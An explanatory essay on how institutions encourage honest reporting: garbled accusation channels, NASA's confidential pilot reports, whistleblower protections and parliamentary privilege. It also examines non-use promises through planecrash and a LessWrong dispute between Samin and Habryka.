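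How an employer describes pay may also affect honesty. *The Effects of Contract Framing on Misconduct and Entitlement* reports an experiment in which participants misreported more under a contract with a penalty than under one with a bonus, because they felt more entitled to the money. Penalties sometimes produce more effort, so here too an employer may have to give up some effort to get more honesty. A director who mainly wants honest reports should describe the engineer's pay as 50 plus a bonus of 20 for success, rather than 70 with a deduction of 20 for failure.

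## Channels that hide the speaker or separate listening from punishing

A good contract protects the engineer from the director who signs it, but the engineer may need protection from someone else. Suppose the engineer's supervisor takes bribes from a builder and lets the builder use thin steel in the bridges. The director badly wants to know about this and would never punish the engineer for reporting it, but the supervisor would.

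Leaving the engineer's name off the report won't help if only one engineer checks the steel. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) proposes garbling, which conceals whether anyone spoke at all. The director should sometimes investigate supervisors whom nobody has accused, and may also have to not act on some accusations.

### Making threats expensive

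In the model, a principal (the director) wants information, an agent (the supervisor) may be misbehaving, and a monitor (the engineer) knows whether he is. The director first announces how often accusations and clean reports will each lead to an investigation. The supervisor then decides whether to take bribes, and tells the engineer what will happen if auditors turn up. Finally, the engineer sends the director an accusation or a clean report. The supervisor never sees the report, but he sees whether the director investigates.

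Under one policy, the director investigates after 90% of accusations and 5% of clean reports. If the two kinds of report are equally common, 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05) = 95% of investigations follow an accusation, so an investigation nearly identifies the engineer as the accuser. Under a second policy, the director investigates after 60% of accusations and 30% of clean reports, and the share falls to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%.

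The second policy also makes it harder for a supervisor to silence the engineer with threats. Even if the engineer sends a clean report out of fear, the supervisor must punish him whenever auditors come, or the threat won't be credible. Auditors come after only 5% of clean reports under the first policy, but after 30% under the second. The supervisor therefore has to punish more often, and each punishment can hurt him too, for example by losing him a good engineer or drawing attention to him. He also has to threaten something worse, because an engineer who keeps quiet now has a fair chance of being punished anyway and so gains less from silence.

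Some made-up values show how much this matters. The bribes are worth 5 to the supervisor, and an investigation costs him 10 if he is corrupt. Investigating a corrupt supervisor is worth 4 to an engineer who told the truth about him and 1 to an engineer who covered for him. Each unit of harm the supervisor does to the engineer costs him 2. A threat of harm r is just large enough to silence the engineer when

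chance of investigation after an accusation × (4 − r) = chance after a clean report × (1 − r)

| | Rates of 90% and 5% | Rates of 60% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest threat that silences the engineer | 4.2 | 7 |
| Chance that the supervisor has to carry it out | 5% | 30% |
| Supervisor's average loss if he threatens the engineer | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervisor's average loss if he lets the engineer accuse him | 9 | 6 |

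Under the first policy, the supervisor threatens the engineer, takes bribes worth 5 and loses only 0.9. Under the second, he would lose more by silencing the engineer than by letting the engineer talk, and either loss would exceed the value of the bribes, so he stays honest. The director reduces corruption by responding less sharply to each accusation.

### What garbling costs the innocent

Honest supervisors pay for this. The director now investigates 30 of every 100 of them instead of 5.

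Ignoring some accusations reduces the number of supervisors with clean reports who must be investigated. In this example, a supervisor gains by making threats only if an investigation is more than about 2.3 times as likely after an accusation as after a clean report. A director who investigated every accusation would therefore have to investigate 44% of supervisors with clean reports. The policy that works with the fewest investigations is to investigate half of the accusations and 22% of the clean reports. Half is enough because a corrupt supervisor loses twice as much from an investigation as the bribes are worth.

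The example so far assumes that an investigation does an honest supervisor no harm. Suppose instead that he loses 4.5 in time and embarrassment. Under the policy of 60% and 30%, he loses 1.35 on average by staying honest, but only 1 by taking bribes, since he gains 5 and loses 6. So he takes the bribes, even though the engineer will report him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this problem "discouraging the honest". They also warn that garbling protects an engineer with a grudge as much as a truthful one, so it can make it easier to accuse an innocent supervisor.

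### Complaints first, enforcement later

The director can deal with the discouraged supervisor by raising both rates, to 80% and 40%. Their ratio is still 2, so threats are still not worth making. The supervisor now loses 1.8 if he is honest and 3 if he takes bribes, since bribery brings in 5 but costs him 8. He stops taking bribes, and the engineer stops complaining.

In this case the fall in complaints is good news, but fear can also reduce complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that any number of complaints received under a single policy is consistent with any share of supervisors being corrupt, from none to all.

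The director learns more by comparing two policies, provided that the ratio between the two rates stays the same. The engineers' reports about a supervisor then change only if the supervisor's conduct changes. If the director doubles both rates and the number of offices with complaints falls from 40 in every 100 to 10, at least 30 supervisors in every 100 must have stopped taking bribes. This holds even if some engineers are malicious and the director knows nothing about what the engineers and supervisors want.

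The practical advice is first to give people enough cover that they complain, then to increase investigations of accused and unaccused supervisors in the same ratio until complaints fall. Complaints may also fall if a director starts by cracking down only on accused supervisors, because the supervisors have silenced their engineers.

A change in British accounting supervision may be an example of the first step. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated a company's accounts only after a credible complaint. It then began to review many companies every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. A company's own auditor is often the best placed to complain but risks losing the client. When reviews are routine, an investigation no longer implies that someone complained. Chassang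 and Padró i Miquel present this only as a suggestive anecdote, and the new policy may have encouraged complaints in other ways, such as by making the panel look more active.

### Garbled answers in a garment factory

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers from two factories by phone and asked whether their direct supervisors had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. For some workers, the survey recorded the answers as given. For others, it automatically recorded two in every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker said.

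Among workers who answered directly, 1.5% reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Garbling nearly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment and raised reports of threats by 45%. Neither chatting with workers first to build trust nor leaving out the name of their team had much effect on its own.

The researchers can work out the true rate of complaints from the garbled records. If 26 of every 100 records are complaints, they know that the survey itself put in 20. The other 6 came from the 80 workers whose answers it left alone, so the true rate is 6 ÷ 80, or 7.5%. The garbling also protects the workers. About 7.7% of those in the garbled groups reported sexual harassment, so if a supervisor got hold of one recorded complaint, there would be only a 29% chance that the worker had made it.

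A company can hardly sack a supervisor on a 29% chance either, but it can learn how common abuse is and how victims are spread across teams. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 72% of teams had at least one worker whom a supervisor had threatened, and 40% had at least one who had suffered sexual harassment. Sacking every supervisor responsible was unrealistic, which pointed towards training and closer monitoring. A team with one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having another, so a company that waited for a second complainant would miss nearly every case.

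Waiting for a second complaint can also make complaints less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2018), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a supervisor with two subordinates and a judge who convicts if the reports make guilt likely enough. When the penalty is very severe, the judge convicts only if both subordinates report. The supervisor then abuses at most one of them, so a conviction requires a report from somebody he did not abuse. As the penalty grows, a pair of reports becomes almost as likely against an innocent supervisor as against a guilty one. Reducing the penalty makes the reports informative again, which is another reason not to begin with harsh enforcement.

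### Who does the garbling

An older survey method, which Warner proposed in 1965, has respondents garble their own answers. A worker might roll a die in private, say yes on a one or a two, and otherwise tell the truth. Frightened workers can ignore the die and say no, and if enough of them do, a yes becomes incriminating again. Automatic garbling avoids this by turning some of their denials into complaints. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) confirmed in laboratory experiments that automatic garbling reveals more of the truth than direct questions do, although having respondents garble their own answers worked better than theory predicted. False accusations caused a slight but persistent error in the results.

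In all of these schemes, the speaker fears a third party. The director hears the accusation and conceals it from the supervisor. This doesn't protect the engineer if he or she fears the director, who hears the accusation before deciding whom to investigate. In that case, someone else must garble the accusation, like the go-between in Bester and Strausz's model who misreports some workers' answers to their employer.

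A machine could do it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest letting the speaker privately choose between two lotteries, one that comes up "investigate" 60% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. The director would see only the result, but the speaker must still trust whoever built the machine. In Bangladesh, outside researchers ran the survey, and workers who thought the researchers might cheat had good reason to keep answering no.

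Garbling also best suits news that can be checked at random without hurting innocent people. Random investigations of supervisors do hurt them, but random inspections of bridges only cost money, so a director who often inspects sound bridges could give plenty of cover to an engineer who wants to report a crack. But when the details of a report matter more than the alarm it raises, removing the speaker's name and passing on everything else usually works better.

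### Why pilots report to NASA

The United States has done this for pilots since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes aviation safety rules and penalises people who break them, but it needs those people to describe their mistakes.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

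The FAA had already granted immunity in 1968 to pilots who reported near collisions, but it ended the policy on the last day of 1971, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), which draws on the agency's own chronology. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that contributors to the FAA's study of near collisions believed the agency had manipulated their data or left it out. When the FAA opened a new reporting programme in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it.

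The FAA recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners. In the article, Connell of the reporting system recalls the condition that the airline pilots' union had set for the FAA: "you cannot be the recipient of the information". NASA agreed to receive the reports instead. It already employed researchers who studied human error in flying, and it could neither fine pilots nor suspend their licences.

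Each report arrives with a strip that identifies the sender. Two analysts read the report, and one may phone the sender with questions. The *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the strip as a receipt and destroys the original. Eisenbraun reports that in the early years about 16% of reports needed a phone call, and NASA reached roughly 70% of those senders. After NASA returns the strip, nobody can ask a follow-up question, so NASA gives up some information to protect the sender.

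### What the FAA promises

The rules, in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), contain two separate promises. The FAA will not ask NASA who sent a report, and it will not use reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still open a case and record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

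- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The second promise works like insurance for a pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude and doesn't know whether the controller noticed. Sending a report cannot alert the FAA, because NASA won't pass on the name. If the controller did notice, the returned strip may save the pilot's licence. So the pilot has a selfish reason to report even a mistake that nobody else may have seen. But the FAA can still record the violation, and another within five years would carry the usual penalty.

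The protection does not cover the most serious disclosures. NASA sends reports of crimes, such as smuggling, to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators. It leaves the names in and sends copies of both to the FAA. These exclusions limit what NASA can learn, but they stop people from using a safety report to escape responsibility for a crash.

Eisenbraun explains that one prompt report originally protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who had not sent one. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to end this "blanket immunity", as he called it, because the agency thought it was hindering enforcement. Pilots' groups objected at once, and Bond settled for a compromise. The episode supports the pilots' earlier caution, since the regulator tried to withdraw the incentive even though the program had worked well for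 three years. In General Aviation News (2012), Connell defends the incentive by arguing that "we can't ask people to open up" and then prosecute them.

### What the reports have achieved

The system received around 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, puts the 2025 average at 11,000 a month. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. According to the FAA's rules, NASA has never breached a sender's confidentiality.

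The reason people report is less clear. The FAA's own programme had run for about a year without result, which suggests that having NASA receive the reports instead mattered. But the aviation organisations also agreed to recommend the NASA system to their members, so NASA's independence may not be the only reason.

NASA has used the reports to send more than 8,150 safety alerts to people who can fix the problem. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA considers the number of accidents prevented unknowable. The number of reports can't show it, because that number can rise when pilots make more mistakes or when they become more willing to admit them. In an evaluation that Eisenbraun describes, aviation groups identified significant safety benefits from the reporting program in 1979,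 while the FAA's answers were mostly negative.

NASA also has no power to correct anything itself, so the benefit depends on what others do with its alerts. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, published in November 2026, found that the FAA had not consistently used the safety information it had to identify emerging hazards. That criticism covers other safety information as well as NASA's reports.

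### Security researchers who look before they report

Unlike a pilot, who needs protection for a mistake, someone who looks for flaws in other people's computer systems may need protection for the search itself. Testing whether a stranger can read a company's customer records can resemble breaking in, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets both prosecutors and companies go to court over unauthorised access.

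In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test a system only to find or fix a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. It does not cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. This limit is sensible because it protects people who look for flaws and report them without also protecting extortion.

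The federal policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, so it would not have prevented the threat that Missouri's governor made against a journalist in 2021. The journalist, who worked at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, had found that a state website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers. The newspaper told the state and held its story until the state had removed the pages. Governor Mike Parson still called the journalist a hacker and sought a prosecution, which the local prosecutor declined to bring.

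Many organisations therefore publish promises of their own. Since 2020 the US cybersecurity agency has required most civilian federal agencies to tell researchers which systems they may test and how to report a flaw, and to promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. A researcher can read this promise before starting, whereas Pentheus's herdsman had to ask for his when he brought his news. But the promise covers only the organisation that makes it, and a flaw often affects several.

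### Parliament's freedom of speech

English members of Parliament once depended on the same kind of promise as the herdsman. In 1523 Thomas More, the Speaker of the House of Commons, asked Henry VIII to let every member give his advice without fear of the king's displeasure. He also asked the king to assume that members meant well, however clumsily they spoke. William Roper, More's son-in-law, recorded the petition in his biography of More.

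The same biography describes Cardinal Wolsey, the king's chief minister, coming to the Commons in person to press for a large tax. He asked for the members' views, and nobody answered. More knelt and explained that so great a visitor had overawed them. Despite the king's goodwill, members were uncomfortable disagreeing with his minister face to face, though their silence also let them avoid agreeing to the tax.

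Later Speakers repeated the request at the opening of each Parliament, but the Crown still decided how freely members could speak. In 1576 Peter Wentworth complained in the Commons that messages from Elizabeth I were stifling debate. The other members stopped him and sent him to the Tower of London, and the queen released him about a month later. Charles I imprisoned several members after a stormy session in 1629, and one of them, John Eliot, died in the Tower three years later.

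The Bill of Rights of 1689 turned the favour into law. Its ninth article bars any court or other place outside Parliament from questioning what members say in its debates. The law was strong largely because Parliament had just replaced one king with two new monarchs and controlled the taxes they needed, so they had a good deal to lose by ignoring it. Members' freedom to speak now had the institutional backing that Foucault said Pentheus's promise lacked.

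The privilege moved the power to punish speech to Parliament itself, which can still discipline its members, as it did Wentworth. Someone who repeats a damaging accusation outside Parliament can also be sued for libel. The privilege covers only speech in Parliament, so an official who privately tells a minister that a war is going badly needs a different kind of protection.

### Whether the law protects people who report at work

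Most speakers are employees, and many countries now forbid employers to punish them for reporting wrongdoing. Employees do not yet report being much safer. The worldwide retaliation rate in ECI's 2023 survey was 46%, the same as in 2020, according to Jaeger's summary of the findings. EU countries were supposed to put the directive on reporting into national law between those surveys, but a worldwide average cannot show whether it helped in Europe.

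In EY's 2024 survey, 16% of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone suffer for reporting, compared with four in ten board members. Board members may hear about more cases. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that four in ten board members thought it had become easier to speak up, compared with 26% of staff.

Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, found that half of those who witness misconduct do not report it. The law firm Outten & Golden notes from the same report that 59% of people who would not report gave fear of retaliation as a reason, and that more than a fifth of employees who knew of their company's policy against retaliation doubted the company would enforce it.

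The American evidence for legal protection looks weaker. Congress gave employees of listed companies protection in 2002 and strengthened it in 2010. But the share of US employees who said they had suffered retaliation after reporting rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). The share of witnesses who reported what they saw also reached a record 69%.

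Those two increases may be connected, because protection can draw in people with more dangerous things to say. Suppose 20 witnesses have fairly safe reports to make, with a 10% chance of retaliation, and speak up under any law. Another 40 would face a 60% chance and stay silent. Two of the 20 who speak suffer retaliation, a rate of 10%. A new law then halves everyone's risk, and the 40 decide to speak too. Now 1 of the 20 and 12 of the 40 suffer retaliation, or 13 out of 60. The measured rate rises to 22%, even though the law halved the risk of speaking for every witness.

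The American figures therefore contain no evidence that the law worked, but they don't prove that it failed. A fair test would have to compare similar reports in places with and without protection, which surveys of people who chose to speak cannot do.

Other evidence suggests that a ban leaves much of the threat in place. Since 1964, US law has forbidden employers to sack people for complaining of discrimination, and courts have long treated sexual harassment as a form of discrimination. But Boudreau and colleagues cite Dahl and Knepper (2021), who found that American employers use the threat of dismissal to stop workers from reporting sexual harassment. A worker who wins in court may get the job or the lost wages back, but only after going without them, so one who cannot afford to wait may reasonably keep quiet.

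## Promising not to use information against the person who gave it

A worker who reports harassment wants the employer to act on the report, but other people with useful information need the hearer not to use it against them. Suppose a cook plans to leave in May and open a restaurant across the street. If she tells the owner in January, they can train her replacement together and agree to share deliveries later. But the owner could sack her in February, or sign her fish supplier to an exclusive contract. Confidentiality would not protect her, because the owner can do both without telling anyone. She needs a non-use promise, which allows the owner to act on her news but not to use it against her.

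### A hearer that even an enemy can tell anything

The most ambitious form of this promise comes from *planecrash*, also known as *Project Lawful*, a web novel of more than a million words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, wrote it under the name Iarwain with a co-author called Lintamande. The hero, Keltham, comes from dath ilan, an imaginary world with advanced science. He dies in a plane crash and finds himself in a country whose god is "Lawful Evil". In the role-playing game the setting is taken from, lawful beings keep their agreements, whether they are good or evil. One reader commented that the novel and related stories had taught them to see honour, honesty and trustworthiness as parts of one thing, "Law".

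Vaniver, a user of the web forum LessWrong who has read the novel, describes the policy in a comment on *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (Samin, 2025). In these stories, anyone can tell a lawful god anything on the condition that the god does not use it to harm them. The god must keep this condition so reliably that even an enemy can count on it, but it doesn't have to like the speaker or share the speaker's goals.

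The case for such a policy is fairly simple. An enemy who trusts the god cannot lose by talking, and so will talk whenever there is something to gain. The god then hears things that nobody would tell a less trustworthy listener. It seems to lose nothing by giving up the chance to use them against the speaker, because without the promise the enemy would have kept quiet.

In *the meeting of their minds*, a later part of *planecrash*, Keltham and a woman called Carissa cast spells to read each other's thoughts. By then he is prepared to destroy the world and she is determined to save it. Mind-reading is a hard test of whether someone is safe to talk to, because neither of them can choose what to disclose. Carissa decides not to make herself willing to think in front of Keltham. The exchange will work if he feels "safe to think around". Otherwise it will fail, and she will have learned that he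 doesn't feel safe.

### The assassin who asks for advice

Vaniver's extreme example is an assassin who tells the target about the plot and asks for changes that both of them would want. Suppose the assassin wants only the king dead, but plans to poison the wine barrel at a banquet, which would also kill fifty guests. The king would rather die alone than with the guests, so he suggests poisoning his cup instead.

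The king then has to drink, because refusing the cup or doubling the guard would be using the information against the assassin. A king who can bind himself to drink saves fifty people. The assassin would tell any other king nothing, and all fifty-one would die.

This is a lot to ask of a king. The prospect of repeated dealings gives him no reason to keep the promise if keeping it kills him, since he won't be alive to hear what later speakers might tell him. The argument also assumes that he would otherwise have learned nothing. Suppose his guards had a one in three chance of finding the poison on their own. The assassin's confession might reduce that chance to zero, because a king who then orders a search of the cellar can't show that he would have ordered it anyway.

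Vaniver thinks the policy requires agreement in advance and that people should rarely agree to it. Vaniver points out that asking someone not to get angry at what you are about to say is a request and doesn't work like a magic spell. People can't easily keep a secret in one part of their minds while thinking with the rest, as the gods in the stories can. Vaniver concludes that the policy is "mostly a plot device".

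### Narrower promises that people can keep

*Blai in WotR*, a different story in the same setting, is more modest about what people can promise. Irabeth, a commander in the Eagle Watch, which defends a city against demons, is teaching a visiting cleric about confidentiality. She describes a thief who discovers during a robbery that the victim belongs to a demonic cult. The thief wants to report the cultist but fears being arrested for the theft. The thief also fears that the Watch might start following them, improve the city's security against their methods, or move its patrols.

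A promise not to use the information against the thief would cover all of these dangers. The thief could also reveal less while negotiating, because they wouldn't need to list each danger. But Irabeth says most people are very bad at keeping such a promise, even when they sincerely try. They may not notice that something they heard months ago has slightly influenced a decision, and they may not know what the speaker would count as harm.

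The Watch therefore makes smaller promises. It will agree not to prosecute a particular crime unless it learns of the crime in some other way. It will agree not to investigate someone unless it sincerely judges that it would have done so without the disclosure. It generally won't promise to leave a security hole open, but it will pay the person who reported it. The thief would lose a way into the building but gain some money, which may make the report worthwhile.

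The owner could treat the cook in the same way. He could promise to keep her on until May and to leave her fish supplier alone, but refuse to promise that he won't lower his prices when she opens. She would know which risks remained, and he would have two rules he could follow without examining his own motives.

### A request that came after the conversation

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin and Oliver Habryka argued in public about how far real people should follow the *planecrash* policy. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and the conference venue Lighthaven. In a conversation at Lighthaven, Samin had told him about the plans of a third party, whom neither named in the debate. According to Samin, Habryka and the third party shared the declared goal of making sure AI doesn't kill everyone, but Habryka disliked the third party and didn't want it to gain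 power. Samin hoped the news would lead them to cooperate.

After the conversation, Samin messaged Habryka to ask him not to act on the information except to talk to or coordinate with the third party. Habryka refused a week later, in a reply that began "lol, no". He wrote that he would not go public with the information but would consider it in his plans. Samin had asked for a non-use promise on somebody else's behalf, and too late to take the information back.

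Samin holds that a good agent leaves nobody worse off for having dealt with it, including enemies whose goals are almost the opposite of its own. Two people who share an interest can exchange information that could hurt one of them without using it that way. He makes an exception for wrongdoing that other people ought to know about. He also accepts that a speaker should ask for information not to be used against them before sharing it. He writes that Keltham would have sighed and said this to someone who asked afterwards, but would have honoured the request anyway, unless the matter was incredibly important or the speaker was trying to harm him.

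When someone asks Habryka to keep a secret after already telling him, he asks himself whether he would have accepted the information on those terms. If so, he honours the request. If not, the speaker can offer something to make up for the burden of keeping the secret. If the speaker offers nothing, he uses his own judgement, tries to respect the speaker's wishes when that is easy, and may make a smaller promise, such as discussing the matter with his team but not posting it online. He describes this as acting "in a timeless fashion", a phrase from decision theory that means choosing the policy that would have looked best before he knew what he would hear, so that learning something valuable does not tempt him to change the terms.

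Habryka's rule can bind the hearer even if he promised nothing beforehand. Suppose the cook tells the owner her plans and only then asks him not to use them. The rule requires him to honour the request if he would have agreed to it at the start, even though he could now gain by refusing.

Habryka also objected to the kind of promise that Samin wanted. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin's later version of the post, quotes messages in which Habryka said that accepting only information that can be used to other people's benefit was close to what he meant by corruption. He believes that secrecy caused most of the major failures in his community in recent years. Someone who promises several factions never to use their information against them may learn a great deal but be free to do very little about it.

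A commenter, David Joshua Sartor, suggested the principle "Don't make my helping you have been a bad idea for me". Samin said this was what he had meant, and Habryka called it a good baseline. But Habryka did not think Samin had helped him, and said he would rather never have heard the information. Samin's policy protects people who say something useful, but he and Habryka disagreed about whether this information was useful.

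### How the two accounts differ

*Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* includes a long exchange of comments in which the two men dispute what each of them said. Their disagreement about policy is hard to separate from that dispute.

Samin and Habryka disagree about what Samin requested. Samin says he asked Habryka not to put effort into using the information against the third party, and never expected him to plan as if he didn't know it. Habryka says he understood the request to rule out any use that would hurt the third party. He cites a message in which Samin said he had no reason to object to Habryka considering the information, as long as this did not hurt the third party's interests.

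Samin and Habryka also disagree about what Habryka would have done. Samin concluded that Habryka would use the information against the third party if he got a good opportunity. Habryka denies this and says he only refused to promise that he would never use it in a way that might hurt them. Another commenter thought Samin had confused "there are cases in which I would share this" with "I would share this whenever it would do harm". Samin answered that Habryka had given no example of when he would hold back.

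Habryka had described an imaginary case in which he would mention the third party's plans to a colleague. The two would then decide to speed up a critical article about someone at the third party, and would pass the information to another organisation already looking into that person. Samin saw this as sharing information to hurt the third party, while Habryka saw it as telling people something relevant to work they were already doing.

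Finally, they disagree about how much Habryka explained. Samin says Habryka never described his rule for late requests in their private messages. Habryka says he raised the idea several times, though he did not set out the whole procedure. Samin thought the lateness of the request was a reason for the refusal, but Habryka says he would have refused an early request too. Samin reports that Habryka had told some people before he replied. Habryka says he treated the information as sensitive. Neither says anyone used it to harm the third party.

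Habryka's colleague Ben Pace offered an explanation in which neither man acted in bad faith. Allies often tell each other things that an opponent could use, he wrote, and expect each other to use them neutrally or helpfully. But people become allies without any formal agreement, so they can misjudge who is an ally. Pace thought that Samin had wrongly taken Habryka for an ally of the third party. Samin gives a different reason, saying that he and Habryka were working on a common project and that he expected high standards from someone in Habryka's position.

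### What a secret costs the person who keeps it

Samin thought the promise would be a very small burden on Habryka. Habryka thought it would be a bigger burden than confidentiality, because he can avoid mentioning a fact but can't plan as if he had never learned it.

The owner would run into this problem with the cook. Suppose that in January he put the chance of her leaving this year at 10%, and then she told him she was going. In March he hears that somebody in the food trade has rented the building across the street. If this is four times as likely when she is leaving as when she is staying, then without her news he would now put the chance at 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. To behave as if she had never told him, he has to make the decisions of someone who puts the chance at 31%, although he is certain. He must also guess whether he would have paid attention to the building at all.

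Some decisions will be ambiguous even if he is honest. A second cook would be useful in any case, and before Christmas he had half thought of hiring one. If he advertises for one in March, he may not know whether he is keeping the promise.

Samin did not want Habryka to go this far. He wrote in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* that he would have been satisfied if Habryka had admitted that the news would affect his plans but agreed to keep it confidential from then on and not to look for ways to use it against the third party. Habryka replied that he still would not know what he was promising, such as whether he could write the information in his private notes or mention it in a weekly memo about Lightcone's plans. A rule against looking for ways to use information is much easier to follow than a rule against being influenced by it, but it is vaguer, and people who want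 to break it can more easily find excuses.

Even simple confidentiality takes effort. *Can you keep this confidential?*, a LessWrong post that Habryka recommended during the debate, calls keeping things private "a moderate cost" that its author must choose deliberately. The author admits to having leaked at least one important piece of private information, and asks people not to assume that anything is private unless the author has said so. Simon Lermen, who commented on Samin's post, noted that a secret can also make dealing with certain people awkward or force the hearer to lie.

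A hearer who wants to keep a secret without lying has to prepare. In *Blai in WotR*, Irabeth advises that a priest who is asked about former cultists in her congregation should say there are "none that I'm permitted to disclose", whether or not anyone has confessed to her. If she gave that answer only when she had something to hide, it would reveal the secret. So she has to give it at least sometimes when she knows nothing, which is tedious, and Irabeth admits that almost nobody remembers to do it every time.

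### When keeping the promise pays

A made-up example shows how much depends on what the hearer gives up by keeping the promise. Suppose a disclosure leads to cooperation worth 10 to the hearer and 5 to the speaker. If the hearer also uses the information against the speaker, the hearer gains another 4 and the speaker loses 12. The speaker then ends up with −7 and would have done better to say nothing.

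A hearer with a reputation for exploiting people hears only from the fraction e who speak by mistake, perhaps because they take the hearer for an ally. This hearer earns 14 from each of them, or 14e on average for every potential speaker. A hearer who always keeps the promise hears from everyone and earns 10 − c, where c is the cost of keeping it. Keeping the promise pays better when

10 − c > 14e

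| Speakers who talk to a known exploiter by mistake | Exploiter's average gain | Keeping the promise pays better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 80% | 11.2 | Exploiting always pays better |

If a hearer gives up little by promising and speakers are well informed, the reliable hearer does much better than the exploiter. With c at 2 and e at 20%, the reliable hearer earns 8 and the exploiter 2.8. The exploiter does better when promising means giving up a lot, or when more than about 71% of speakers keep making the mistake. The exploiter also does better until someone notices, because every speaker then yields the full 14.

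Neither Samin nor Habryka recommends exploiting people, so the table does not decide between them. On these numbers, their policies agree most of the time. If c is 2, Habryka would have the hearer honour a late request, because the hearer would have accepted 10 − 2 = 8 in advance. The policies differ when c is above 10. If c is 12, a hearer who keeps the promise ends up with −2 and would rather never have heard the information. Samin would still protect the speaker unless the matter is incredibly important, while Habryka would let the hearer refuse.

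A payment can settle such a case. The speaker gains 5 from cooperation and could give the hearer 2, keeping 3 and leaving the hearer no worse off than before the conversation. Habryka wrote in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* that the closest he could have come to a deal was to keep the information private in return for "a really small favor", and Samin replied that this would have worked. But the payment should depend on the hearer's loss. A speaker who has already talked would pay almost 12 to avoid the harm, and a hearer who charged that much would be running something like a blackmail business.

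Habryka's rule does better than a blanket promise when the hearer can tell in advance which secrets will be more of a burden to keep. Suppose every secret is worth 10 to the hearer, but the burden of keeping it is 2 for half of all secrets and 12 for the other half. A hearer who accepts every secret gains 8 on half of them and loses 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. A hearer who accepts only the less burdensome half averages 4 across all the secrets offered. However, speakers may be unable to say which kind of secret they have without giving it away, as when the cook would have to ask the owner for a promise about "a restaurant that might open across the street". A hearer who can't sort the secrets must accept or refuse them all, and should accept them if the average burden is below 10. If the heavier burden were 20, accepting them all would average −1, and the hearer should refuse.

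Refusing to promise also has a drawback, because speakers may read too much into the refusal. In this example, speaking is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. When a hearer won't promise, a speaker who expects the hearer to use the information every time will therefore say nothing, while one who expects it one time in ten will speak. Joern Stoehler commented on Samin's post that the debate had made him "a tiny bit more wary" of talking in front of Habryka, because he might let something slip and have no easy way to fix it. Habryka answered that people should conclude only that he had once refused a promise that Samin thought reasonable.

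### Disclosures that tie the hearer's hands

If a hearer accepts every condition, people have a reason to tell him things just to stop him from acting on them. Suppose a rival restaurant plans to take over the owner's fish supplier. The owner has a 50% chance of hearing about the plan from the supplier. If he does, he can block it, and he gains 4 while the rival loses 12. The rival visits him first, explains the plan without being asked, and adds that he must not use this against them. If the owner always honours such conditions, the visit saves the rival an expected loss of 6. The owner loses an expected gain of 2, takes on the burden of keeping quiet, and receives nothing in return.

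If a fraction s of disclosures are traps like this one, the hearer's average gain from a disclosure falls to 10 − 12s − c. If c is 2, the gain reaches zero when two-thirds of disclosures are traps. The fraction is likely to rise once people know the hearer's policy, since traps are very easy to set.

Both policies give the owner some protection. Habryka says he wants to avoid being easily exploitable, and under his rule the owner can refuse the request because he would never have agreed to hear the plan on those terms. Samin's Keltham doesn't have to honour a request from someone who is trying to harm him, though the owner would then have to judge what the rival intended. An exception for information from another source also helps, because the owner can act if the supplier later tells him about the plan. But the rival may complain that the owner only asked the supplier because of the visit.

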